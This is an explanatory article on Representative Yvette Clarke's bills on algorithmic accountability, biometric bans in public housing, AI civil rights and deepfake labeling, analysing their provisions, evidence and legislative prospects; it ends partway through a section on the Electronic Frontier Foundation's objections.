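# Yvette Clarke's bills on algorithmic accountability and deepfake disclosure

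## Yvette Clarke and her civil rights argument for regulating automated systems

Yvette Clarke is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Brooklyn, New York. Since 2019 she has sponsored three main bills on artificial intelligence and related software. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make large companies study their automated decision systems, which are software whose output is used in decisions about people. The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act would require labels on deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered audio, images or video that make a person appear to say or do something they did not. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would require political ads to disclose AI-generated content. None has become law.

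### Career and offices

Clarke, the daughter of Jamaican immigrants, grew up in the Flatbush neighborhood of Brooklyn. From 2002 through 2006 she sat on the New York City Council, in the seat her mother, Una Clarke, had held. According to her office's official biography, she cosponsored Council resolutions criticizing the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 surveillance law, and calling for a national moratorium on the death penalty. She entered the U.S. House in January 2007 and has represented New York's Ninth District, in central and south Brooklyn, since 2013.

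Clarke's most useful position for advancing these bills is her seat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where she is a senior member. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, her Senate partner on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, described her as the committee's vice chair in the Congressional Record (2019). The committee handles consumer protection and telecommunications, and it oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC investigates companies, sues them over unfair or deceptive practices, and writes binding rules where Congress has told it to. A House bill that gives the FTC a new job therefore normally goes to Clarke's committee.

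As of December 2026, she also chairs the Congressional Black Caucus, the organization of Black members of Congress. Yvette Clarke's office (2024) announced in December 2024 that members had elected her the 29th chair for a two-year term. MaGee (2026) reports in *Troy Carter Elected To Lead Congressional Black Caucus Into New Era* that on December 2, 2026, members chose Troy Carter of Louisiana to succeed her in January. The post gives its holder a platform and a bloc of potential cosponsors (the Caucus expects a record 68 members in the next Congress), but no power to bring a bill to a vote.

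### How a House bill advances or lapses

Any member of the House can introduce a bill. The Speaker refers it to the committee or committees responsible for its subject, and the committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and a vote. Most bills never get past this stage. If the committee approves a bill, the majority party's leaders decide whether the full House votes on it, and the Senate must then pass the same text before the president can sign it. Sponsors often arrange for a companion bill with matching or closely related text in the other chamber, so that both chambers can work on the proposal at once.

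Bills that have not become law by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and their sponsor must reintroduce them with new numbers and often new wording. This is why Clarke's bills carry a year in their names. Her 2025 bills lapse when the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Hakeem Jeffries, another Brooklyn Democrat, is in line to become Speaker, according to *Hakeem Jeffries poised to become first black speaker of the House* (Boggs, 2026). Clarke can then reintroduce her bills in a House that her own party controls.

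### The argument, step by step

Clarke has made her case mostly in short statements at the introduction of each bill. Those of 2019, 2022 and 2025, with some help from her Senate partners, add up to one argument:

1. Companies hand important decisions about people to software.
2. Flaws in the software's data and design make it repeat existing discrimination.
3. The person who loses a home, a job or a loan this way often cannot see what happened.
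4. Civil rights apply as fully to a decision by software as to a decision by a person.
5. So companies must look for the harm and answer for it, whether or not they intended it.

Clarke's claim about delegation has grown stronger. In 2022 she said that decisions on college, health care, housing and prison had become "increasingly void of human input" (Yvette Clarke's office, 2022). By September 2025 she was describing corporations that "offload the final decision to AI systems" (Yvette Clarke's office, 2025). Whether this is true varies by company. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter, for example, leaves more to human judgment than software that rejects them outright.

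In 2019, Clarke traced discrimination in software to the people who write it. *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), published by Ron Wyden's office, quotes her as saying "Algorithms have authors" and warning that without oversight their products can reflect "the biases of those behind the keyboard". By 2022 she cited "faulty datasets" as well as biased programming. A programmer without any prejudice can still train a system on records of prejudiced decisions, so a company would have to examine its data and results and could not rely only on its engineers' good faith.

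In 2019, the sponsors cited cases of discrimination by automated systems but gave no estimate of how often it happens. Wyden's office pointed to a charge by the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that Facebook had let advertisers discriminate by race, religion and disability, and to a Reuters report that Amazon had shut down a recruiting tool biased against women. The charge was an accusation, and Amazon dropped its tool voluntarily, but the two cases make it credible that automated systems can discriminate. Clarke said in 2025 that "countless" people have faced such prejudice, and no count exists. Impact assessments, in which companies study how their systems perform and whom they may harm, are partly meant to produce the missing evidence. The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, which supported the 2019 bill, went further than Clarke and held that algorithms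 will be biased for as long as humans are. Clarke's claim that they "can" reflect bias is easier to defend.

Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey, a cosponsor, stated most clearly that victims cannot see the harm. In 1969, real estate agents steered his parents away from certain New Jersey neighborhoods. His parents found out and prevailed with the help of local advocates and federal law. Booker contrasted their case with houses that a buyer never learns are for sale and job openings that never appear on an applicant's screen, where people cannot complain because they don't know the offer existed.

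Clarke said in 2019 that algorithms "shouldn't have an exemption from our anti-discrimination laws", but those laws contain no general exemption for software. HUD, for example, charged Facebook under the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Existing law mostly lacks a way for people outside a company to find the discrimination, and much of the case for new legislation depends on this gap. If victims could easily detect discrimination, lawsuits under the old statutes might be enough, and requiring companies to search for it would be harder to justify.

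The last two steps of Clarke's argument are moral. The first is the equality of rights, which she put most plainly in 2025: "Americans have the same civil liberties online as they do wherever else". Few opponents would deny this as a principle. The second, a duty to answer for unintended harm, is more open to dispute. In 2022 she wanted companies held responsible for the effects of their systems "intended or not". This is close to the legal idea of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others and the business cannot justify it. Someone who thinks discrimination requires intent could accept all of Clarke's factual claims and still reject her conclusion. Even people who share her view of responsibility could doubt that assessments written by the companies themselves will find much.

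Clarke's argument concerns harm to individuals and groups from systems already in use. Her statements introducing the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, 2022 and 2025, and her housing bill on facial recognition, deal with discrimination, privacy and consumer safety. None of them mentions the loss of human control over advanced AI or the risk of a catastrophe. Her deepfake bills add deception to her list of concerns. When she criticizes companies for offloading the final decision, she describes an "unthinking algorithm" that finds someone unworthy for no good reason. She objects that the software is too crude for the authority companies give it, whereas people who worry about loss of control mostly fear systems that are too capable.

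### Facial recognition at the front door

Clarke's most concrete example came from her own district, where tenants at Atlantic Towers, an apartment complex in Brownsville, Brooklyn, objected to their landlord's plan to install facial recognition. Their protest prompted a federal bill, according to Yvette Clarke's office (2019). She announced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act in July 2019 with Representatives Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts and Rashida Tlaib of Michigan. The three reintroduced it in 2021, 2023 and 2025. *Bill Seeks to Ban Use of Biometrics in Public Housing* (Yoo, 2025) lists the latest version as H.R. 3060.

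The bill would prohibit facial and other biometric recognition, which identifies people by physical traits, in most federally funded public housing. It would also require HUD to report to Congress on where and why such housing uses facial recognition, who the affected tenants are, and what the technology does to their privacy, civil rights and access to fair housing.

The ban might not have helped the tenants who inspired it. The bill covers homes with HUD assistance, but Clarke's office described Atlantic Towers only as a rent-stabilized community. Rent stabilization is a New York limit on rent increases, mostly in private buildings, and it does not by itself bring federal money. Tlaib's example matches the bill more closely because Detroit's police were bringing Project Green Light, a program with a facial recognition component, into HUD-funded properties in her district.

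In 2019, Clarke gave two reasons for the ban: facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of color, and there were no adequate safeguards on how landlords stored and shared the data. She said a public housing tenant "should not be the guinea pig" for the technology "just to enter their own home". Tenants also have less choice than shoppers, who can go to another store if they dislike face scanning, while a family in subsidized housing may have nowhere else to live.

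### What the tests found

The best-known early evidence on accuracy is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how accurately three commercial programs classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of legislators from African and European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never rose above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study did not test whether the programs could recognize who a person was.

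Direct evidence on facial recognition came in December 2019, after Clarke had introduced her bill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests such software, ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. The rate of false matches, in which the software takes two different people for the same person, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. It was high for African and East Asian faces and higher for women than for men. The rate of false non-matches, in which the software fails to recognize someone, differed much less, usually by a factor below three. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did not have the high false match rate on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is part of the cause, as one would expect from Clarke's argument.

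At an apartment door, a false non-match locks a tenant out, and a false match lets a stranger in. A tenant can learn little about either risk from the ratio between groups' error rates without knowing the underlying rate. Suppose a building enrolls 700 tenants and the software compares each visitor with all of them. If the chance of a false match is 1 in 100,000 per comparison, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger matches somebody is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^700, or about 0.7%. For a group with a rate ten times as high, it is about 6.8%. If the lower rate is 1 in 10 million instead, the same tenfold gap gives 0.007% and 0.07%, a difference few tenants would ever notice.

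The main reply to Clarke is that the best systems are now much better, with much smaller gaps between demographic groups. NIST had already found in 2019 that a few highly accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches. In a January 2024 review, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded that differences in false non-matches had become very small for the most accurate algorithms. Even with the best Western algorithms, false matches remained more common for women, older people and people of African and Asian descent, though the rates were low in absolute terms.

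Clarke's own statements have moved the other way. In 2019 she spoke of the technology "in its current state" and left room to discuss its use later, once someone had dealt with bias and privacy. In April 2025 she called it "too inaccurate and too defective" to trust, as Yvette Clarke's office (2025) quoted her, but gave no test results. That description is out of date for the leading algorithms under good conditions. It may still be fair for a cheap system with a badly lit camera, and a landlord may not buy the best product or set it up properly. The wrongful arrests in Detroit that Tlaib cited in the statement from Yvette Clarke's office (2023), including that of a woman eight months pregnant, show the harm an error can do when police act on it.

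Better accuracy doesn't resolve the privacy objection and may strengthen it, since a system that never misses a face keeps a more complete record of when tenants and their guests come and go. The National Low Income Housing Coalition, which endorsed the bill, grants in its *Memo to Members* that the technology may improve security, but lists unwarranted surveillance and misidentification among the risks. The strongest case for the ban today rests on surveillance and tenants' lack of choice.

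Before Clarke introduced the bill, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, used the equality argument against a ban. He argued in an ITIF statement (2019) that public housing tenants should have the same innovations as other Americans, and that facial recognition can be easier to use and more secure than the alternatives. His point has some force against a flat ban, which would deny the system even to tenants who wanted it, but less where a landlord imposes the system on tenants who object, as in Brownsville. A rule requiring each tenant's consent and an ordinary key as an alternative would address much of both complaints.

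Clarke proposed banning this one technology in this one setting. She has asked only for testing and reporting of results for the much wider range of software that companies use in hiring, lending and housing.

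## The Algorithmic Accountability Act: making companies assess automated decisions

Clarke has tried to make that testing and reporting a legal duty through the Algorithmic Accountability Act. She and Senators Wyden and Booker have backed four versions, in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2025. Each would direct the FTC to require large companies to conduct impact assessments of their automated decision systems. The 2019 version differs most from the others in which systems it covers and how much people outside the company would learn.

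### The 2019 bill

Clarke introduced H.R. 2231 on April 10, 2019. The law firm Jones Day explained in *Proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act Targets Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the bill applied to companies within the FTC's jurisdiction that made more than $50 million a year, held personal information on at least one million people or devices, or mainly bought and sold consumer data.

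Such a company would have had to assess its "high-risk" systems. The official summary, which appears in LegiScan's *US HB2231* (2019), gives several separate grounds for calling a system high-risk. In substance, a system qualified if it did any of these things:

- posed a significant risk to privacy or security, or of inaccurate, biased or discriminatory decisions
- helped make important decisions by extensively evaluating people's behavior, work, health or finances
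- handled sensitive information, such as race or health data, about a significant number of people
- systematically monitored a large public place

The company would have had to describe the system, weigh its benefits against its costs and risks, and reasonably address any problems it found. It could have published the assessment or kept it private. The bill required no regular reports to the FTC, so a rejected applicant might never have learned that an assessment existed.

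The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, objected to the bill's scope in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019), which called the definition of a high-risk system broad and urged Congress to study the subject before legislating. The complaint was fair, because the bill also covered high-risk "information systems", which process personal data without deciding anything. A fitness app that stored heart readings for many users could have needed an assessment even if nobody used the readings to accept or reject anyone.

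ProPublica's *H.R.2231* (2019) lists 31 cosponsors, all Democrats. The bill went to a House subcommittee the day after its introduction and died there.

### From high-risk systems to critical decisions

In February 2022 the sponsors introduced a much longer bill, which Privacy World (2022) lists as S. 3572 in the Senate and H.R. 6580 in the House. It dropped the high-risk tests and focused on critical decisions, those that significantly affect a person's access to, or terms for, things like work, housing, credit, education or health care. This addressed much of the Center for Data Innovation's complaint, since the fitness app would no longer be covered unless its output fed into one of these decisions.

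The definition of the software itself became wider. *Algorithmic Accountability of 2022 Section by Section* (Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin, 2022) defines an automated decision system as any system, software or process whose computation "serves as a basis" for a decision or judgment, which could include a spreadsheet. The list of critical decisions is therefore nearly the only limit on the bill's scope, and some entries are loosely defined. For example, the list includes the cost of short-term lodging, so the FTC would have to decide whether a hotel chain's pricing software makes critical decisions.

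To reduce secrecy, the rewrite would also require companies to send summary reports to the FTC, which would publish part of the information in a searchable public repository. The threshold for suppliers would be $5 million in receipts, a tenth of the general threshold, because a company that uses a system often cannot examine how another company built it. The FTC would gain 75 staff to handle the work, 50 of them in a new Bureau of Technology. *Lawmakers Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act* (Hendrix, 2022) lists six Democratic senators who joined Wyden and Booker.

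The sponsors reintroduced the bill in September 2023 with the same basic design. Wyden had 11 Senate cosponsors this time, according to U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), but neither chamber passed the bill.

### What the 2025 bill would require

Wyden introduced S. 2164 in June 2025, and Clarke introduced H.R. 5511 in September. The bills have the same thresholds, main duties and timetable. The details below come from the Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025).

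A company that uses an automated decision system to make critical decisions is a covered entity if it meets one of these conditions:

- It averages more than $50 million in annual receipts over three years.
- Its equity is worth more than $250 million.
- It uses identifying information on more than one million people, households or devices to develop or run such systems.
- A company that meets one of the first three conditions substantially owns or controls it.

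Suppliers to these companies qualify at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity.

The bill covers only companies within the FTC's jurisdiction, which excludes banks, federal credit unions, airlines and most nonprofits. Lending is on the bill's list of critical decisions, but a bank could use software to reject mortgage applicants without assessing it under this bill. A nonbank mortgage lender of the same size would have to comply. The list does not include prison, one of the examples Clarke gave in 2022.

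Before deploying a new system, a covered entity would examine the process it replaces, including any known harms. This matters because a flawed program may still be fairer than the people who made the decision before. The entity would then test the system's privacy and performance, before launch and in use. It would look for unequal performance by race, color, sex, gender, age, disability, religion, family status, socioeconomic status and veteran status, and by combinations of these where it has the information. It would also record where its data came from and whether people can contest a decision or opt out, though the bill does not give them a right to do either.

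If the company found a likely serious harm, it would have to make a timely "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" it. The company could leave a harm in place if it documented its reasons, including a compelling, nondiscriminatory interest that it could not serve another way.

The full assessment would stay with the company. The FTC would receive a summary before launch and another every year, including the results of the tests for unequal performance. The public repository would have to include the company's name, the decision it automates, its data sources where possible, the types of performance measure it uses and a link for appeals, but it would not have to include the test results. A rejected tenant could learn that a landlord used software and how to appeal, but not how often the software turned away people like her. The bill would therefore only partly address Clarke's complaint that people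 cannot see how software has treated them.

The bill would treat each violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, for which the FTC can seek a civil penalty of more than $50,000. State attorneys general could also sue under the bill, but individuals could not.

The FTC would have two years to write the rules, which would take effect two years after that. If the bill became law in mid-2027 and the FTC took the full two years, the first duties would begin in mid-2031.

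### Two definitions in one proposal

The House bill regulates "covered algorithms", while the Senate bill keeps the term "automated decision systems". Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, an unofficial summary of the House bill, describes a covered algorithm as a process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques. The Senate definition also covers ordinary statistics and other data processing.

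If a landlord scores applicants on a spreadsheet and subtracts 20 points for any past eviction filing, the Senate bill would cover that score. The House bill might not, unless the FTC or a court treated simple arithmetic as a "similar" technique. Excluding simple arithmetic would be a poor choice, because a crude formula can discriminate as effectively as a neural network. The House bill does expressly mention software that ranks information, such as a program that puts some applicants at the top of a leasing agent's list. The Senate bill probably covers this too, if the agent relies on the ranking.

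The Senate bill has a separate term, "augmented critical decision process", for the whole procedure around the software. A company would have to study how its staff use a score as well as the score itself. According to Congress Docket, the House bill applies the assessment to the algorithm.

### An example: tenant screening

Suppose a vendor with $8 million in annual receipts sells tenant-screening software to two landlords, one with receipts of $60 million and the other with $20 million. All three companies are independent, and none crosses the equity or personal-data thresholds. Under the Senate text, their duties would be as follows.

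| Company | Is it a covered entity? | What must it assess? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor, $8 million | Yes. It has more than $5 million in receipts and supplies a company that has more than $50 million. | The screening software |
| Landlord, $60 million | Yes. It has more than $50 million in receipts and uses the software to choose tenants. | Its process for choosing tenants, including the software |
| Landlord, $20 million | Unclear. It falls below the general threshold, but the wording for suppliers may catch it. | Nothing, or the same things as the larger landlord |

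The larger landlord would have to tell the vendor that it is a covered entity, so that the vendor knows its duties. Each would have evidence the other lacks, since the vendor knows what data it used to build the software and the landlord knows whether its agents follow the recommendations or overrule them for applicants they like.

Whether the bill covers the smaller landlord depends on the word "deploys." The $5 million threshold applies to a company that "deploys" a system developed for use by a larger company, and the bill defines "deploy" to include "use" as well as sale. The smaller landlord uses software that the vendor developed for the larger one, so under a literal reading it is a covered entity and must assess its own process too. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5511*, a guide to the House bill, describes the lower threshold as one for firms that build algorithms for large clients, which fits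 a two-tier design better. The sponsors could resolve the ambiguity by limiting that clause to companies that sell or license systems.

If the smaller landlord is exempt, its tenants would still benefit somewhat from the vendor's tests of the shared software, but nobody would have to check how the landlord uses the results. If the vendor had designed its product only for small landlords, it would have no duty either.

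### Can companies assess themselves?

The current bill may require too little of companies, although the Center for Data Innovation thought the first version required too much. Companies would choose the tests, run them and write up the results, and they would do so only "to the extent possible". The bill lists acceptable reasons for leaving something out, such as missing information from a supplier or demographic data too sensitive to collect. A landlord that never records applicants' race might therefore report that it could not test for racial differences. The bill mentions estimating race from proxies such as ZIP codes, but does not clearly require it.

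The bill also does not define unequal performance. The screening software might approve 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, while 90% of the approved tenants in each group pay on time. The groups fare very differently when compared by approval rate, but the same when compared by how often approved tenants pay on time. A company could emphasize the second figure while describing its method honestly. The bill allows the FTC to prevent this by prescribing measures for each kind of decision.

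It makes sense to start with the companies' own assessments because they have the data. Some companies can't perform some of the tests, so a rule without exceptions would encourage them to make up answers. The bill would require them to list every requirement they could not meet and explain why. It would also require them, where possible, to consult outsiders, who could include independent auditors. The FTC could compare thousands of reports, notice that one lender had skipped a test its competitors completed, and use its existing powers to demand the underlying records.

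All this depends on the enforcing agency having enough staff and being willing to investigate. The bill would require at least 50 appointments to the Bureau of Technology and permit 25 more in enforcement, but Congress would have to provide the money separately. Without active enforcement, companies could easily treat the reports as a formality.

Supporters have sometimes described the bill as stronger than it is. In the statement from Yvette Clarke's office on the 2025 bill, Portia Allen-Kyle of the civil rights group Color Of Change said it would help by "stopping AI and computer systems from discriminating against us". The bill does not ban discrimination. Older civil rights laws would still apply, but a company could comply with the bill by finding a disparity, trying to reduce it, failing and reporting the failure. In the same statement, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America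 said, more accurately, that the bill would reduce the "information imbalance" between individuals and companies.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

Clarke introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (H.R. 6356) on December 2, 2025, with 21 cosponsors. Unlike the Algorithmic Accountability Act, it would ban discrimination, forbidding companies to sell or use an algorithm that causes or contributes to a disparate impact in areas such as work, housing and health care.

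Under this bill, if someone such as a tenant showed that an algorithm affected groups differently, the company would have to prove that the practice was necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Even then, the company would lose if another practice could serve that interest with less difference between groups. The tenant would not normally have to identify which part of the program caused the difference, because the bill treats the algorithm as a single practice unless the company proves that its parts are separable. This would help people challenge complex models that even their developers may find hard to explain.

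Before deploying an algorithm, a company would judge whether harm was plausible. If so, it would need a full evaluation. If not, it would record the finding and send it to the FTC. ExecutiveGov's *Lawmakers Revive AI Civil Rights Act to Prevent Algorithmic Discrimination* describes independently audited assessments before and after deployment. The auditor could not have helped build or use the algorithm, and could not have a financial interest in the company beyond routine payment for the audit. This clearly improves on self-assessment, though an auditor who wants repeat business still has a reason to please the client. There might also be no audit at all if the company decides that no harm is plausible.

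The bill defines developers and deployers without a minimum size, so it would cover the vendor and both landlords in the example. It would also let individuals sue, and it extends to areas that the Algorithmic Accountability Act leaves out, including criminal justice, elections and government benefits.

The bill would expose companies to much greater legal risk. A business that tested its software honestly might create evidence for a lawsuit against itself. The bill exempts the use of an algorithm solely for self-testing, but that does not protect a company that finds a problem and keeps selling the product. By comparison, the Algorithmic Accountability Act creates less legal risk for companies that report problems, which also gives them less reason to fix those problems.

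### Has the bill influenced other laws?

The best evidence of borrowing from Clarke's first bill is in the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (COPRA), another failed federal bill, which appeared some months later, in late 2019. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Federal Privacy Bill Would Require Audits of Algorithmic Decision-Making* quotes COPRA's definition of algorithmic decision-making, which includes processes derived from "machine learning, statistics, or other data processing or artificial intelligence techniques". Clarke's bill used the same words. Coincidence is unlikely, but a 2018 New York City law had already defined automated decision systems in very similar terms.

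The case that Clarke's bill influenced Colorado's 2024 AI law is weaker. As enacted, the law required many companies to assess high-risk systems and take reasonable care against discrimination, although the legislature postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Its central term, "consequential decision", resembles Clarke's "critical decision", and both definitions refer to "similarly significant" effects. But Colorado had used much the same phrase, with a similar list of subjects, in its 2021 privacy law, before Clarke's bill contained any such list, so the state could have written its AI law without consulting her bill.

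European Union law seems to have influenced the Algorithmic Accountability Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018, requires "data protection impact assessments", and the 2019 Senate bill's official title in the Congressional Record uses the same term. Three of that bill's tests for a high-risk system also match the three main cases in which the GDPR requires an assessment: extensive evaluation of people, large-scale use of sensitive data and systematic monitoring of public places. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, ten months before Clarke's bill turned to critical decisions. In *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Jakob Mökander, Luciano Floridi and colleagues argued that each proposal could learn from the other. Their comparison does not show that the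 drafters of either proposal copied the other, and a common European source explains much of the similarity.

Clarke's bill, H.R. 5511, has adopted newer language: the term "covered algorithm" appeared earlier in Senator Edward Markey's *AI Civil Rights Act*. A New York State Senate bill has nearly the same definition as Clarke's AI Civil Rights Act, but the resemblance alone doesn't show who copied whom.

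### Preemption and prospects

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would leave all of these state measures in force. Its last section bars it from preempting, or overriding, any "State, tribal, city, or local law". States could add stricter duties, and the federal rules would protect people in states that had none.

President Trump, by contrast, wants federal legislation to override state AI laws that conflict with national policy. His executive order of December 2025 called for such legislation and criticized Colorado's law, and drafts followed in 2026. Supporters argue that a company operating nationwide should not have to satisfy dozens of different regimes. Clarke's bill would do little to reduce that burden. It would direct the FTC to coordinate with state regulators, but a landlord with buildings in ten states might still have to prepare a federal assessment and several state ones.

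Preemption would suit companies best if the federal law were weak, since they would escape stricter state rules and face only light federal duties. The choice is harder if the federal law is strong. Clarke's current bill offers its opponents no concessions. She could offer to preempt overlapping state assessment rules in exchange for industry and Republican support, but she would risk losing civil rights groups that want states free to go further.

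So far no Republican has cosponsored the legislation. At the end of August 2026, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) listed 30 House cosponsors for H.R. 5511, one fewer than the 2019 bill had. LegiScan listed seven for the Senate bill, down from 11 in 2023. Both bills were still in the committees that first received them. If Democrats control the House in January, a reintroduced bill would face one fewer obstacle, but Clarke would still have to persuade fellow Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee. In May 2026, LegisLetter counted only five cosponsors among the committee's 23 other Democrats.

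## The DEEPFAKES Accountability Act: labels, penalties and free speech

Two months after introducing the first Algorithmic Accountability Act, Clarke proposed the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, which would require people who make convincing, potentially harmful deepfakes for the internet to label them. She has introduced it three times, and no version has made it out of committee.

### From watermarks to content provenance

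In May 2019, a video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words, spread on social media. It drew more than 2.5 million hits on Facebook, according to *Clarke introduces bill to combat high-tech altered videos* (Frost, 2019). Facebook made the video less visible but refused to remove it. Clarke introduced H.R. 3230 on June 12, a day before the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes. With the 2020 presidential election approaching, she said she wanted to prevent "election interference from both foreign and domestic players".

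CJR, a journalism review, noted that some people call videos like the Pelosi one "cheapfakes", because they take only ordinary editing software to make. Clarke's bill would probably have covered the video anyway, because its definition includes fakes made by any technical means. The later versions exempt footage of real people that hasn't been substantially modified by digital means, so a court might have to decide whether slowing a video down counts as substantial modification.

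The 2019 bill had 28 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to BillTrack50's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019), and died in a House subcommittee on crime. Clarke tried again in April 2021 with H.R. 2395, which ended in the same subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2021). In September 2023 she introduced H.R. 5586 with Glenn Ivey, a Maryland Democrat.

The main technical change came in 2023. *Defending Each and Every Person from False Appearances by Keeping Exploitation Subject* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021) required an embedded digital watermark in any deepfake with moving images. The 2023 bill instead calls for technologies "such as content provenance technologies", which attach technical information to a media file to record how someone made or altered it. It also explicitly mentions generative AI.

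The bill's stated purpose also shifted. Clarke's statement at the 2019 launch concentrated on elections, but the Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke (2023) later described the original bill as a way for victims of deepfake pornography to seek justice. The AGORA database of AI policy lists the 2023 bill as defunct in its entry *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act, Sec. 2 ("Transparency Requirements")* (2023). Clarke does not appear to have reintroduced it since.

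### What the 2023 bill would require

The final text, U.S. House of Representatives' *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (2023), applies to anyone who produces an "advanced technological false personation record" and intends or expects it to go online. For a living person, a recording or image falls under this term if it meets all of these conditions:

- It falsely shows the person saying or doing something, and depends substantially on technical means, not on a human impersonator.
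- A reasonable person would believe it, given its quality and where it appears.
- What it shows causes harm or tends to.
- The person did not consent.

The bill defines harm broadly, to include embarrassment and "the alteration of a public policy debate". It covers a deepfake of a dead person only if the deepfake is likely to further a crime or to interfere improperly in an election, official proceeding or policy debate.

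The required label depends on the medium.

| Medium | Required label |
|---|---|
| Video with sound | A spoken statement, written text on screen throughout, and a link or icon |
| Image or silent video | Written text on screen throughout, plus either a description of the alteration or a link or icon |
| Audio | A spoken statement at the start, with more in recordings longer than two minutes |

Spoken statements and the text on a video with sound must briefly describe the alteration. Moving images also need provenance technology, but still images and audio do not.

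A maker who leaves out the label faces a civil penalty of up to $150,000 per record, whatever the motive. Prison, for up to five years, is possible only if the maker left it out knowingly and one of four further conditions holds:

1. The deepfake contains sexual imagery, and the maker meant to humiliate or harass the person shown.
2. The maker meant to cause violence or an armed or diplomatic conflict, or to interfere in an official proceeding such as an election, and the deepfake posed a credible threat of doing so.
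3. The maker was committing a crime related to fraud, false personation or identity theft.
4. The maker was a foreign power or its agent, trying to influence an American election or policy debate or do something else that it may not lawfully do.

The same penalties apply to someone who strips the label from a deepfake in order to distribute it.

The person depicted could also sue for her actual losses plus the maker's profits, or for a fixed sum if that was greater. The fixed sum would be $50,000 if the deepfake harmed her or created a tangible risk of harm, $100,000 if it also showed extreme or outrageous conduct, and $150,000 if it contained explicit sexual imagery meant to humiliate or harass her. Fixed sums help because few victims can calculate the monetary value of damage to their reputation.

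The bill would also require companies that sell software they expect people to use for deepfakes to build in the ability to add labels and provenance data. Online platforms would need the same ability and a system for detecting deepfakes, but the bill does not require them to label or remove the ones they find. The FTC would enforce both sets of requirements. The Department of Homeland Security would set up a task force on detection technology and a program for platforms to warn each other and news organizations about malicious deepfakes.

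### An example: a cloned voice

Suppose a man clones a school principal's voice, makes a five-minute recording in which she insults her students, and posts it without a label. Under the bill, the recording would need a spoken statement at the start and at least one more in each two-minute period "thereafter". This most naturally means one between minutes two and four and perhaps another in the last minute, as the bill doesn't specify whether an unfinished period counts.

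The principal could sue for $50,000, or for $100,000 if a court found the insults extreme or outrageous. She could not claim the $150,000 available for visual sexual content. The students could not sue, because the recording does not impersonate them. The government could separately seek a civil penalty.

The man has not yet committed a crime under the bill, even if he wanted to humiliate her, because the humiliation condition also requires sexual imagery. He would commit one if he knowingly omitted the label and used the voice to trick the school's bookkeeper into wiring him money. If the principal were running for office, a recording that gave her supporters the wrong election date would probably be a crime too. A recording that only made her look cruel might not be, since the bill does not define interference in an election. Lipkowitz (2020), in *Manipulated Reality, Menaced Democracy*,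 read the 2019 version as not covering domestic political fakes at all.

Now suppose the cloned voice announces that geese will replace the teachers, and the man posts it on a comedy page. No reasonable listener would believe it, so the recording falls outside the definition, and an explicit exception for parody also covers it. It needs no label, and the principal has no claim under the bill. If a stranger then cut out a plausible ten seconds and reposted them, liability would be less clear. The stranger removed no required label, so the answer would depend on whether a court treated the clip as a new deepfake.

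### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 1943, the Supreme Court held that public schools could not force students to salute the flag. When a law dictates what a speaker must say, known as compelled speech, the government usually has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Courts are more lenient about factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial advertising.

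Clarke's label is factual, but many of the people who would have to add it aren't advertising anything, so the government would probably face the stricter test. It also could not justify the requirement simply by saying that a deepfake is false. In *The Right to Lie with AI?*, Stewart and Littau (2026) find strong protection for false political speech in *United States v. Alvarez*, the 2012 Supreme Court decision that struck down a law against lying about military honors.

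A label is still a milder measure than a ban, because the maker can publish whatever he likes alongside it. According to a summary by Ezel (2025), New Mexico's attorney general considered the disclaimer required by a state law on campaign deepfakes constitutional, but probably not when applied to satire and parody. Much of the case for Clarke's bill therefore depends on how well it protects satire.

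### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, criticized the bill in June 2019. It acknowledged that the bill exempted parody that no reasonable person would take for real, but objected that the text did not say who had to prove that a work qualified. A comedian might therefore stay silent rather than risk a penalty.

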